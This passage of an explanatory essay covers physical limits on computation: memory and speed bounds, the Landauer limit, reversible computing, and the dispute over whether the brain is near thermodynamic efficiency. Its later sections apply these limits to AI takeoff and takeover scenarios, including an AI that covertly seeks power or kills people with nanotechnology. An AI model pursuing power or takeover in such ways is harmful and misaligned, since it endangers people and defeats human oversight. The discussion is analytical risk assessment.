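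These disputes hardly change the limit on a computer's memory. Casini's formula can halve the limit for an object near the centre of a sphere. Bousso derived a stricter version of the bound that uses the object's narrowest width, which would limit a one-kilogram laptop one centimetre thick to 1.3 × 10^41 bits instead of 10^42. Bousso recalls Bekenstein saying in conversation that he meant his bound as a "rule of thumb".

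### Lloyd's calculation

For speed, Lloyd used the Margolus–Levitin figure for a whole kilogram, 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. An exact memory limit would require a complete theory of particles and gravity, so he estimated the highest entropy that known physics would allow a kilogram in a litre to have, rather than using the Bekenstein bound.

Matter has the most entropy when its energy can spread over as many states as possible. Lloyd therefore imagined converting the whole kilogram into radiation inside the litre. The energy of thermal radiation is proportional to its volume and to the fourth power of its temperature, so the energy of one kilogram in one litre gives a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. The entropy is 4E/3T, or 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2 converts this to 2.13 × 10^31 bits.

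This calculation includes only photons. Neutrinos and other light particles would add some entropy, and at a slightly higher temperature electrons and positrons would begin to appear in large numbers. But the entropy grows only as the fourth root of the number of particle species, and Lloyd notes that 10,000 times as many species would increase the memory only tenfold.

### Why the two memory limits differ so much

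Lloyd's figure is about 75 billion times smaller than the Bekenstein limit for the same mass and volume. The gap arises because the Bekenstein limit grows in proportion to energy, while the entropy of radiation in a fixed volume grows only as energy to the 3/4 power.

Photons with longer wavelengths have less energy. A photon with a wavelength equal to the machine's circumference has an energy of ħc/R, so the energy E in a kilogram of matter would be enough for X = RE/ħc of them, or about 1.8 × 10^41. The Bekenstein limit is roughly 9X bits, or nine bits for each of these photons.

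Real photons cannot store that much. Only a few patterns of such long waves fit into a litre, and photons in the same pattern are identical, so the only information is how many each pattern contains. A number as large as 10^41 takes fewer than 140 bits to write down. To store more, the machine must spread its energy over a vast number of patterns, most of which have shorter wavelengths and therefore more energy per photon. Thermal radiation is the best compromise. At the temperature of the ultimate laptop, its characteristic wavelength is about 2.5 × 10^-11 metres, smaller than an atom, so the energy of one kilogram produces far fewer photons. The memory comes to about 2.5 × X^(3/4) bits, and 9X is 7.5 × 10^10 times that.

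Adding particle species could not realistically close the gap, because it would take about 3 × 10^43 times as many. Bekenstein (2014), in *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems*, concluded more generally that ordinary thermodynamics sets a maximum ratio of entropy to energy for large objects at a fixed volume or pressure, and that a simple quantum argument usually limits this maximum far more tightly than the universal bound does.

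A black hole reaches the Bekenstein limit, but one the size of a one-litre sphere would have a mass of about 4 × 10^25 kilograms, or seven Earths. For one kilogram in one litre, 1.6 × 10^42 bits is a safe upper limit that no known arrangement of matter approaches. Lloyd's figure of 2 × 10^31 bits is less firmly proven, because it depends on which particles exist, but it is a much better estimate of how much such an object could store.

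### What the ultimate laptop would be like

Lloyd compares the machine's memory to "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". The memory would be at nearly a billion kelvin, about 40 times hotter than the centre of the Sun. No solid container could hold it, and Lloyd concedes that "packaging issues alone" make the limit unlikely to be reached.

The operator would also have to prepare the machine's photons in a precisely arranged state, even though the radiation would look like a random explosion to an outsider. Lloyd assumes that the operator controls this state completely and that nothing outside disturbs it. He uses entropy to count the states the machine could be in, while the entropy of its actual state stays at zero.

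Dividing 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second among 2.13 × 10^31 bits gives 2.5 × 10^19 flips per second for each bit. Light takes a little under 10^-9 seconds to cross the machine's ten-centimetre width, so a bit flips about ten billion times before a signal can cross it. Between two flips, light travels about 10^-11 metres, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom, so a bit's next state can depend only on its closest neighbours.

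For this reason the ultimate laptop has to compute in parallel. It could do well at a task that divides into a huge number of pieces, each of which can run for a long time without input from the others. A single chain of reasoning, where each step needs the previous result, would leave almost all of the machine idle. The operator could make bits faster by concentrating the energy in fewer of them, but this would reduce the memory.

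Parallelism and the gap between the two memory limits both depend on the size of the machine divided by the wavelength of its radiation. Lloyd shows that this ratio is roughly the number of times a bit flips while a signal crosses the machine, and it also accounts for the factor of 75 billion between the memory limits. A machine that reached the Bekenstein limit would need almost no parallelism, because a signal could cross it in about the time of one flip.

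Errors are a more serious difficulty. A computer that corrects an error has to get rid of the information about what went wrong, and the ultimate laptop can do so only by radiating it from its surface. Lloyd assumes that it emits these bits as thermal radiation at its own temperature, which would let a one-litre cube dispose of about 7 × 10^40 bits per second. The laptop performs about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, so if more than about one in ten billion goes wrong, errors will accumulate faster than it can remove them.

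Radiating at that rate takes 4.04 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output of 3.8 × 10^26. The machine would emit the energy equivalent of its entire one-kilogram mass several times per nanosecond, and all of that energy would have to be replaced. Lloyd takes this as a sign that any real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed. The machine needs that much power to remove errors at the highest possible rate, and one that made fewer errors could use less.

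Hot, dense matter can process information in a limited sense. Lloyd gives the example of heavy nuclei colliding in the accelerator at Brookhaven, which can perform about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits before they fly apart. Physicists choose how the nuclei approach each other, so they could in principle program the collision. Lloyd expects the results to be useful for studying nuclear matter, but not for everyday computing.

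### The black-hole version

Shrinking the laptop without changing its mass makes its computation more serial, because signals have less distance to cover. The extreme case is a black hole, which for one kilogram would have a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, about a trillionth of the radius of a proton.

The energy is unchanged, so the black hole can still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Its memory falls to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, about five petabytes, which a few racks of disk drives could hold. The memory falls because the size has shrunk by a factor of 4 × 10^25, and the Bekenstein limit has shrunk with it, from 1.6 × 10^42 bits to 3.8 × 10^16. The black hole's memory exactly equals this limit because a black hole has the most entropy possible for its size. A bit now takes about as long to flip as a signal takes to travel around the horizon, so every bit can influence every other at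 each step.

Black holes lose mass by radiating, and smaller ones lose it faster. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would last about 10^-19 seconds, long enough for about 10^32 operations. He regards this lifetime as an upper bound, because such a hot black hole would probably emit more kinds of particles than he assumed and disappear sooner.

To use the black hole as a computer, the operator would have to encode the problem in the matter that formed it and read the answer from subtle correlations in the radiation. This would work only if black holes release the information that falls into them, as Lloyd thought string theory suggested, and only if someone can arrange the initial matter so that the black hole does the desired calculation. He left both questions to a future theory of quantum gravity. No known technology could compress a kilogram of matter into a black hole.

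### Ordinary matter

Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter is more useful, because a computer can approach it without converting its atoms into energy. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stores one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons carry out the logic, each bit can go through about 10^15 operations per second, for a total of 10^40.

By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, this rate requires the logic to have about 1.7 million joules available, roughly a tenth of the chemical energy in a kilogram of sugar. Giving up the rest-mass energy therefore reduces speed by between ten and eleven orders of magnitude, but memory by only six. For this reason, Lloyd expected the memory limit to be easier to approach than the speed limit. He pointed out that over fifty years engineers had gone from storing about one bit per square centimetre to one per square micrometre,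 an improvement of 10^8, and he thought a similar improvement was conceivable over the next fifty.

Some small quantum computers of the time, which used nuclear magnetic resonance, already stored a bit in a single nucleus, with the direction of its spin representing 0 or 1. The nucleus flipped as fast as the theorem permits for the energy of its interaction with a magnetic field, but that energy was tiny, so the machines were slow. They show that storing one bit per nucleus is possible, but not that anyone could control 10^25 nuclei at once.

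Moving data in and out would also be hard. Lloyd considers a memory of 10^23 bits and a connection that carries 10^12 bits per second. Reading or writing the whole memory through that connection would take thousands of years, so such a machine would need an enormous number of parallel connections.

For comparison, *Natural Intelligence* (2025) estimates that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21 operations per second. However, it counts a FLOP as one operation, and a million H100 chips would match the figure. Even if the true total is a thousand times higher and each FLOP takes a million elementary operations, one kilogram of Lloyd's ordinary matter could perform ten billion times as many operations per second. The objection that the ultimate laptop would explode does not apply to this lower limit.

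Lloyd estimated that the computers of 2000 were forty orders of magnitude short of the ultimate laptop. He calculated that Moore's law would take 250 years to close the gap, though he thought it "highly unlikely" that the trend would last that long. The result depends heavily on the assumption of steady doubling and much less on the starting point. With a doubling every two years, a tenfold error in the speed of today's machines changes the date by less than seven years.

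### The whole universe

The same reasoning gives a limit for all the matter in the observable universe. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) starts from the density of matter ρ and the age of the universe t. Light has had time to travel about ct, so the matter within that distance has an energy of about ρc² × (ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives the maximum number of operations per second, and multiplying by t gives a maximum of about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang.

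For memory, Lloyd again imagines converting all the matter in the universe into radiation. Raising 10^120 to the three-quarters power, as with the laptop, gives 10^90 bits. If gravity can also store information, the holographic bound allows about 10^120 bits, though he warns that a proper calculation needs a quantum theory of gravity. By his deliberately high estimate, human-made computers had performed about 10^31 operations in the two years before he wrote, and at most twice that ever.

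Lloyd interprets these numbers in three ways. They are the most that any computer could have done since the Big Bang, and the least that a quantum computer would need to simulate the whole universe. If the universe is itself regarded as a computer, they are also the amount of computation it has done so far. Lloyd admits that this third interpretation is controversial, but a limit on machines doesn't depend on it.

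For future computation, the expansion of the universe matters more than its age. The expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies will eventually move permanently out of reach, and any civilisation has access to only a finite amount of matter. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), calculated how much energy a civilisation could collect if self-replicating machines spread out at nearly the speed of light, turned the matter they met into radiation and beamed it home. Energy sent from more than halfway to the horizon would never arrive, and the expansion would weaken the beams sent from closer in. Only one sixty-fourth of the energy within the horizon, about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, would reach home.

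An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, because its horizon gives off faint radiation, as a black hole's does. A computer can't stay colder than this without spending energy on cooling. Krauss and Starkman divided the energy collected by the least energy needed to process one bit at that temperature, and got 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future. If the machines instead computed where they are and sent back only their results, each would have limited time before it lost contact, and the total would be about a sixth as large.

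Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years for any civilisation. At one doubling every 18 months, that is 400 doublings, enough to take a computer from one bit to about 10^120 bits. Because this growth is exponential, using everything a civilisation could ever gather, instead of Lloyd's one kilogram, would extend the trend by only about 350 years.

Krauss and Starkman's figure of 10^120 bits assumes that processing each bit uses energy, which a reversible computer might avoid. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which considers how a civilisation might survive indefinitely, calls reversible computing "highly promising" but gives the main objection, that erasure cannot be reversible. A machine that never erased anything could reuse its memory only by undoing earlier work. Even so, n bits have 2^n possible settings, so a machine with 10^120 bits could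 go through vastly more than 10^120 steps before it had to repeat itself. The figure is therefore more convincing as a limit on how much a civilisation could store than on how long it could compute.

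## The Landauer limit on energy, and whether the human brain is already near it

Krauss and Starkman's total for all future computation assumes that a computer uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, the Landauer limit, for every bit it processes. This limit applies to ordinary chips as much as to a civilisation that harvests galaxies. It also underlies the most developed argument that physics is an obstacle to a fast takeoff. Jacob Cannell, a programmer with a background in deep learning and graphics chips, argued in 2022 and 2023 that the human brain is already close to the limit for ordinary computers, so machines that match it will have little room left to improve.

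### Merging two states into one

According to Physics World, Rolf Landauer of IBM proposed in 1961 that any computation that destroys information produces entropy, and he calculated the minimum heat that erasing one bit releases.

Take a memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. It has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. A reset leaves only one possible state, and the entropy is k ln 1, which is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the cell lost. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, which gives

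Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the Landauer limit is (1.38 × 10^-23) × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. One joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

The same result follows from a box containing a single gas molecule. A removable wall divides the box in half, and the molecule's position on the left or right represents 0 or 1. To reset the bit to 0, an operator removes the wall and slowly pushes in a piston from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. Halving the volume of a one-molecule gas at constant temperature takes kT ln 2 of work, or more if the piston moves faster, and all of that work leaves the box as heat.

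The operator does this without knowing where the molecule is. *Deconfusing Landauer’s Principle* criticizes popular summaries for leaving unclear what "entropy" means. Here it measures uncertainty about the cell. A machine with a separate record that the cell holds 1 can flip it to 0 without releasing heat, but it will have to release heat if it later erases the record to reuse its space.

Landauer's formula covers only the simple case of two equally likely states and surroundings at one temperature, as Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). The modern version sets the minimum energy at T times the drop in entropy, whatever the computation. A cell that holds 0 nine times out of ten has only 0.47 bits of entropy, so resetting it can take less than half of kT ln 2. *Extending Landauer’s Bound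 from Bit Erasure to Arbitrary Computation* (2015) uses a generalised bound to relate the energy reaching an organism or robot to the most computation it can do per unit of time.

Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, regards Landauer's principle as almost a restatement of what temperature is, namely the exchange rate between energy and entropy. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), he mentions some loopholes. A computer can put a finite amount of entropy in parts that store no data, but these eventually fill up if it runs continuously. In rare environments, a machine could use up angular momentum instead of energy. In laboratory tests of the limit, very specialised devices have erased bits using close to the minimum energy, but Riedel says useful, scalable computers are "not remotely close" to it.

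### Why heat comes first

A computer that turns one joule into heat every second can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits per second under the Landauer limit. That is 13 orders of magnitude below the speed limit for a computer that contains one joule, which could perform up to 3 × 10^33 operations per second without using the joule up.

Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter stores one bit per atomic nucleus, or 10^25 bits in total. Erasing them all once would release at least 29 kilojoules, about the energy in two grams of sugar. But if each of the kilogram's 10^40 operations per second erased a bit, it would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An irreversible machine would vaporise long before it came near the speed limit, and it could store far more data than it could keep overwriting without overheating.

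Real chips are also much closer to the Landauer limit than to the speed limit. The speed limit requires an H100 to contain only 5 × 10^-14 joules. If each of its 1.5 × 10^20 transistor-cycles per second erased one bit, the Landauer limit would require the chip to give off at least 0.43 watts of heat. It draws several hundred watts, roughly a thousand times as much.

### How much more efficient chips could become

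A thousandfold gap per transistor becomes a much larger gap per FLOP. At 10 erasures per 8-bit FLOP, the Landauer limit allows 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Davidson and colleagues put today's chips at about 10^13, which gives

(3 × 10^19) ÷ 10^13 = 3 × 10^6, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude

With 24 erasures per FLOP, the gap would be 6.1 orders of magnitude. The gap depends more on which chips and workloads are used to represent today's hardware. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, estimate the energy used to train two language models by assuming 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, a fortieth of Davidson and colleagues' figure. At that efficiency, the limit is about eight orders of magnitude away. Wolpert's estimate for silicon in 2020 was seven or eight.

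The H100 uses about a thousand times the Landauer minimum per transistor-cycle. Each 16-bit FLOP takes some 148,000 transistor-cycles, although an ideal circuit would erase only a few dozen bits. The switches and the circuit design therefore contribute similar shares of the gap between the chip's energy use and the Landauer minimum, though the split is rough because many transistors don't switch in every cycle.

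Davidson and colleagues also cite Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, which estimates that current types of chips could become about 200 times more efficient. This would cover 2.3 of the 6.5 orders of magnitude. The remaining factor of 15,000 would require a different kind of device, so chipmakers will probably reach the limits of their current technology well before they reach the thermodynamic limit.

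On Earth, cooling the chips does not lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. At 3 kelvin, the minimum heat per erasure is a hundred times smaller than at 300 kelvin. But a refrigerator then has to move that heat into a room at 300 kelvin, and even a perfect refrigerator uses enough energy to bring the total back to kT ln 2 at room temperature.

### Reversible computing

*Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces the study of reversible computing to Charles Bennett, who began looking in 1973 for algorithms that save energy by making more of their steps reversible.

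One reversible step is the controlled NOT, which flips a second bit only if the first is 1. If the second bit starts at 0, it becomes a copy of the first. Repeating the step turns it back to 0. Different starting states always lead to different results, so the step loses no information.

A long calculation made of reversible steps fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would use as much energy as reversibility had saved. Bennett's solution was to compute the answer, copy it into blank memory and then run the calculation backwards, which returns the rest of the memory to its original state without erasing it. According to Riedel, Bennett's 1989 method makes a large computation at worst two to three times slower and needs only modestly more memory.

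Wolpert doubts that this saves any energy. He argues that the machine's owner has to erase the old input and everything the machine stored along the way before using it again. Riedel answers that for most interesting computations, the intermediate results take up far more memory than the input and output, often exponentially more. Running the computation backwards clears the intermediate results without using energy, leaving only the input and output to erase. Riedel seems to be right about AI, since a chatbot's answer contains perhaps tens of thousands of bits, while producing it can take many trillions of FLOP.

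Reversible computing has other drawbacks. Takahashi and Hayashi show that a reversible machine can copy any amount of data with arbitrarily little heat, provided it has a supply of blank memory. Preparing that memory takes energy, which has to be included in the total. The heat also approaches zero only as the time taken approaches infinity. Slower steps require more hardware to produce the same output per second, so reversible computing is better suited to a takeoff limited by power than to one limited by chips.

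AI hardware in 2026 is still irreversible. Replying to a critic in the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), Cannell described the field of reversible computing as more or less one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students, and said engineers did not agree that it was viable. Riedel argues that making logic reversible is not worthwhile as long as chips lose thousands of kT per operation for other reasons. Takahashi and Hayashi estimate that present training systems use many orders of magnitude more energy than the Landauer limit, and attribute the gap to engineering losses such as idle hardware, data movement and cooling.

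### Cannell's case against a fast takeoff

Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argues that if engineers build an AI as capable as a person on hardware as efficient as a brain, the speed of further progress depends on how much better the hardware can still get. If the brain is six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it, and AI systems that design chips might make that time much shorter. If the brain is already near the limits, AI will reach the human level only when chips have little room left to improve.

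Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again. Cannell quotes the passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023).

A rough calculation supports Yudkowsky's figure. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough for 7 × 10^21 erasures per second at the Landauer limit. Open Philanthropy's estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second. If each FLOP takes ten erasures, the brain needs 10^16 erasures per second, about 700,000 times fewer than the limit allows.

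Cannell thinks that calculations like this one count the wrong thing. His first point is that heat can accidentally flip a bit stored with very little energy. By his figures, a bit energy of 0.02 electronvolts, about the Landauer limit, gives an error rate of 49 per cent, and 0.1 electronvolts gives 1 per cent. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules.) A processor that made an error in one step out of a hundred would be useless, so he puts the energy needed for a reliable bit at about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times the Landauer limit.

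Cannell then adds the wiring, treating a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long and counting one bit energy each time a bit moves to the next tile. The result is about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit per millimetre, or 10 with low voltages and elaborate error correction. Real chips are in this range. The same rule gives 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain's nerve fibres, and he finds estimates of their actual consumption within about an order of magnitude of that.

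The last part concerns synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. Cannell argues that a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength in analogue form, using amounts of charge to represent numbers. A count of N charge carriers varies randomly by about √N, so telling 256 levels apart (8-bit precision) takes roughly 256², or 65,000, carriers, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. At the brain's low voltage, each multiplication then uses about 6,000 electronvolts, so 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second require 0.1 to 1 watt.

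Cannell puts the brain's power consumption at about 10 watts and concludes that it is probably within about an order of magnitude of the limit for its size. He also notes that his predicted number of charge carriers matches estimates of how many ions cross the membrane when a synapse fires.

Cannell uses the same reasoning to explain why brains are slow. A brain-like machine that uses 10 watts at a thousand cycles per second would use 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. Conventional chips save some of this energy by keeping less memory close to the arithmetic, but then they have to fetch data from further away. A brain stores its connection strengths where it uses them. Cannell calculates that reading the connection strengths of a brain-sized network from a graphics chip's external memory would take almost 3 kilojoules each time, or 300 kilowatts at a hundred readings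 per second.

### Reliability, wiring and arithmetic

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil accepts that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine doesn't have to lose the barrier's energy when it erases the bit. It can lower the barrier, push the bit to one side and raise the barrier again, recovering much of the energy. Only kT ln 2 has to become heat, even if the erasure is extremely reliable. DaemonicSigil points out that Frank makes the same point in a paper Cannell cites, one section after the formula Cannell uses.

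Cannell replies that every conventional computer loses the whole bit energy, and that Frank's later section is about hypothetical reversible machines. He is right about existing computers. But erasing a bit still counts as erasure if the barrier's energy is recovered, so 1 electronvolt is the energy lost by a particular way of building switches, not the Landauer limit for irreversible logic. It is less clear whether anyone could recover the energy in practice, because the signals that raise and lower the barriers must be generated, which can also waste energy.

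The wiring estimate has a similar problem, because moving a bit does not erase it. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had already excluded light signals and superconducting wires as impractical inside a chip, since light has a wavelength about a thousand times too long and superconductors need cooling. DaemonicSigil answers that some superconductors work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and that an argument about practicality is no longer an argument from thermodynamics.

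The critics also found that ordinary wires can use less energy than Cannell's figure. A commenter called spxtr calculated that 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable turns 0.906 watts of a 1-watt input into heat while carrying up to about 160 billion bits per second. That is roughly 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, a two-hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. The example shows that the losses in chips come from engineering constraints, but it does not prove that chips can improve, because such a cable is much too thick to wire a chip.

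Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, identifies one of these constraints in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a signal along a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both. Losses in the wire grow with the square of the voltage, so they are several hundred thousand times larger than they need to be. Engineers could avoid this with tiny voltage converters in front of each transistor, or with a different kind of switch, such as a microscopic mechanical contact. Prototypes of some of these exist, but Byrnes doesn't particularly expect them to reach commercial chips.

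Byrnes also rejects the tiles. When the voltage rises at one end of a short wire, it rises along the whole wire almost at once, so there is no row of separate bits for the signal to overwrite. Cannell took the match between his formula and real chips as strong evidence for the formula. Byrnes gets a similar number from the textbook formula for charging a wire to 500 millivolts, and regards the match as a coincidence.

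The assumption of analogue arithmetic affects the estimate most. According to DaemonicSigil, physics does not require multiplication to use quantities of charge. The minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is below 0.32 electronvolts (2 × 8 × 0.02), whereas Cannell's synapse needs about 6,000. Using the lower number in Cannell's calculation reduces the minimum for all the brain's synapses from between 0.1 and 1 watt to between 5 and 50 microwatts. The brain's 10 watts are then between 200,000 and 2 million times the minimum, a range that includes Yudkowsky's figure of half a million.

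Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether a rival machine has to do arithmetic the way a synapse does. Cannell objects that DaemonicSigil's figure of 0.32 electronvolts omits the energy needed for reliable switching and for the wires inside a digital multiplier. Multiplying by his factor of 50 for reliability gives about 16 electronvolts, still several hundred times less than a synapse uses. The wiring could add a lot more, but the critics dispute the minimum energy it requires.

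Cannell's estimate also depends on his assumption of 8-bit precision. By the square-root rule, 5 bits would need only about a thousand carriers, and he cites measurements showing that some synapses have an average precision of around 5 bits. He argues that the most precise synapses account for most of the total energy use because energy use grows steeply with precision.

DaemonicSigil's broader objection is to the word "thermodynamic". The second law is one of the most secure claims in science, so a conclusion that appears to follow from it seems more certain. If the brain did turn out to be the most efficient computer anyone could build, it would be because practical limits are much tighter than thermodynamic ones. Practical limits can be overcome, as in Markov's example of chipmakers printing features that were supposedly too small for the light they used.

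### What experts expected, and how the prize ended

Two years before Cannell wrote, Riedel and Wolpert considered, at Open Philanthropy's request, whether the Landauer limit could cap the computing power needed to match a brain. Both accepted that 20 watts allows at most about 10^22 erasures per second, though Wolpert accepted this only as a first rough estimate. Both expected the brain to do far less computing than that.

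Riedel thinks the brain is very unlikely to compute anywhere near the Landauer limit. Most of what happens in its cells is maintenance, which produces entropy but computes nothing. Biological systems sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Engineers have found it extraordinarily hard to build useful computers that operate near the limit, and he thinks it reasonable to guess that evolution has not produced one either.

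Wolpert's opinion is more mixed. He expects neurons to be very far from the limit, because so much machinery goes into sending one bit along a fibre. But he also helped to show that ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, compute within about two orders of magnitude of the limit, and he thinks the brain's very high energy use must have put strong pressure on it to become efficient. He says he doesn't know the figure for neurons. So Cannell is right that parts of biology are remarkably efficient, but that doesn't show that thinking is efficient too.

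Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had found Cannell's view persuasive enough to give a talk on it, set up a contest to test it. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), he offered a reward for serious engagement with the technical claims and ruled out any verdict on who was right. The post drew more than a hundred comments. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he gave 150 dollars each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil. Erdil had been the first to suggest checking the claim against a real cable. Cannell paid part of the prize money himself.

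All four winners had challenged Cannell's claims. Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that he had become "much more skeptical". He thought the tile model was probably invalid and wanted it peer reviewed, but he still found many of Cannell's points about brain and computer design sensible. He called his judgement a layman's. The calculations by Byrnes and spxtr are better evidence against Cannell than the award is, because anyone with an electronics textbook can check them.

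### Measuring intelligence per watt

Later papers disagree as widely as Cannell and Yudkowsky did, mainly because they count different things. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain performs 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, about six orders of magnitude below the Landauer limit. But this estimate of the gap compares FLOP directly with bit erasures. If each FLOP takes ten erasures, the gap is 3.8 to 5.8 orders of magnitude.

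*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) reaches almost the opposite result. It attributes about 3 of the brain's 15 to 20 watts to computing and communication, and finds that this is only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum. The calculation assumes a maximum of 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second, each erasing 128 bits, as though neurons worked with 64-bit numbers. With 10^15 operations per second and 10 erasures each, the same formula puts the brain 100,000 times above the minimum. Nobody has measured how many bits a brain erases, so the result depends mostly on the number assumed.

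Brains can be compared directly with chips without using the Landauer limit. *More than MACs* (2025) multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate and divides by 20 watts, which gives between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips it surveys fall below the lower figure, but some that use 4- or 8-bit numbers reach or exceed it. If Epoch is right that chips can improve another 200-fold, conventional hardware could far surpass the brain on this measure, which would count against Cannell's argument. But the measure omits much of the energy used to move data, which is central to that argument.

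Synaptic operations may also be the wrong unit. A commenter on the prize announcement points out that a chip's FLOP rate measures exactly how many pairs of numbers it can multiply or add per second, while a brain's rate of synaptic operations doesn't correspond to any such task. Even if every synapse is as efficient as possible, some other arrangement might produce the same thought with far fewer operations.

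Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to relate energy to performance instead. He scores a system's intelligence I by how well it does on a weighted set of tasks, and assumes that I is at most α × N, where N is the least number of irreversible operations the work requires and α is the intelligence gained from each. A real machine performs F times as many, so over a time τ it uses power P = F × N × kT ln 2 ÷ τ. Dividing the power by the intelligence gives

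P/I ≥ F × kT ln 2 ÷ (α × τ)

Better hardware lowers F and better algorithms raise α. Nobody knows how large α could become, so we cannot use the formula to calculate how much intelligence a watt can support. Perrier also assumes a link between intelligence and irreversible steps. He defends it by arguing that planning merges many possible histories and that memory requires forgetting, but he acknowledges that it is unclear how far this holds. The link would not hold for a mind that ran mostly on reversible logic.

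Takahashi and Hayashi separately measure how much a system learns about its environment per joule and how much control over that environment it gains per joule. For a system that reuses its memory, they derive an upper limit on learning of about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule of heat. They also compare two versions of Pythia, an openly available language model. The larger version took about 4.4 billion joules more to train and encodes a billion-token text in 450 million fewer bits, a gain of about 0.1 bits per joule.

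The gap between 0.1 and 3.5 × 10^20 is more than 21 orders of magnitude, but it doesn't measure the room for improvement, because it depends on the length of the test text. A text ten times longer would have given ten times as many bits for the same training energy. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend such numbers only for comparing systems under identical rules. They conclude that the diminishing returns from training larger models come from algorithms and engineering, and that thermodynamics plays no noticeable part.

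### Conventional computers, and more of them

When critics pressed him, Cannell clarified that his limit covers only conventional, irreversible computers of the kind people know how to build. He agreed that he should have said so more consistently and that reversible or quantum machines could eventually do better, but he did not think this damaged his case. If someone claims that a coming nuclear test will ignite the atmosphere, he wrote, it is enough to show that this test won't, without proving that no future technology could.

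In the scenario he had in mind, an AI slightly smarter than people, running on ordinary chips, rewrites its own code, becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient within days or hours, and then kills everyone with nanotechnology. One of his critics replied that rewriting software doesn't change the thermodynamics of the hardware, so a limit on the hardware cannot prevent this. Cannell argues separately that the brain's software is also reasonably efficient, but he calls this argument "softer and less quantitative". A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted that a takeoff requires hardware as efficient as the brain, and suggested that it could begin with algorithms as capable as the brain's.

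The simplest objection to Cannell's argument is that, even if he is right about efficiency, an AI isn't limited by the size of a skull or the power that food can supply. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* wrote that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. If each brain-equivalent used 10 watts, as the brain does, a one-gigawatt power station could run a hundred million of them. Another commenter compared birds with jet aircraft, noting that a bird may use less energy per mile but can't carry passengers across an ocean.

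Cannell expects AI to surpass people, and he thinks that AI systems seeking power would more likely work covertly or outcompete humans economically than attack with nanotechnology. He answers the factory-sized brain argument by saying that such a brain would take time to build. When he wrote in 2023, Nvidia made fewer than a million of its best chips a year, and he said that even a tenfold increase could not happen quickly. He may well be right that this would slow a takeoff, but the Landauer limit does not determine how fast factories can grow.

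## How much compute, power and speed a takeover story needs

A factory-sized brain is dangerous only if it is big enough for what it has to do. Some descriptions of AI takeovers, or of AI systems that might attempt one, specify the number of chips, the number of copies or the thinking speed. Comparing these figures with the physical limits requires a common unit, and the most convenient is the computing power of a human brain.

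### The compute that matches a brain

The figure of 10^15 FLOP per second for a brain comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), which Open Philanthropy commissioned. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four estimation methods.

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. Cannell's count of 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic multiplications per second is a calculation of this kind. Carlsmith finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. There are arguments for numbers above and below that range, and he finds the case for lower numbers stronger.

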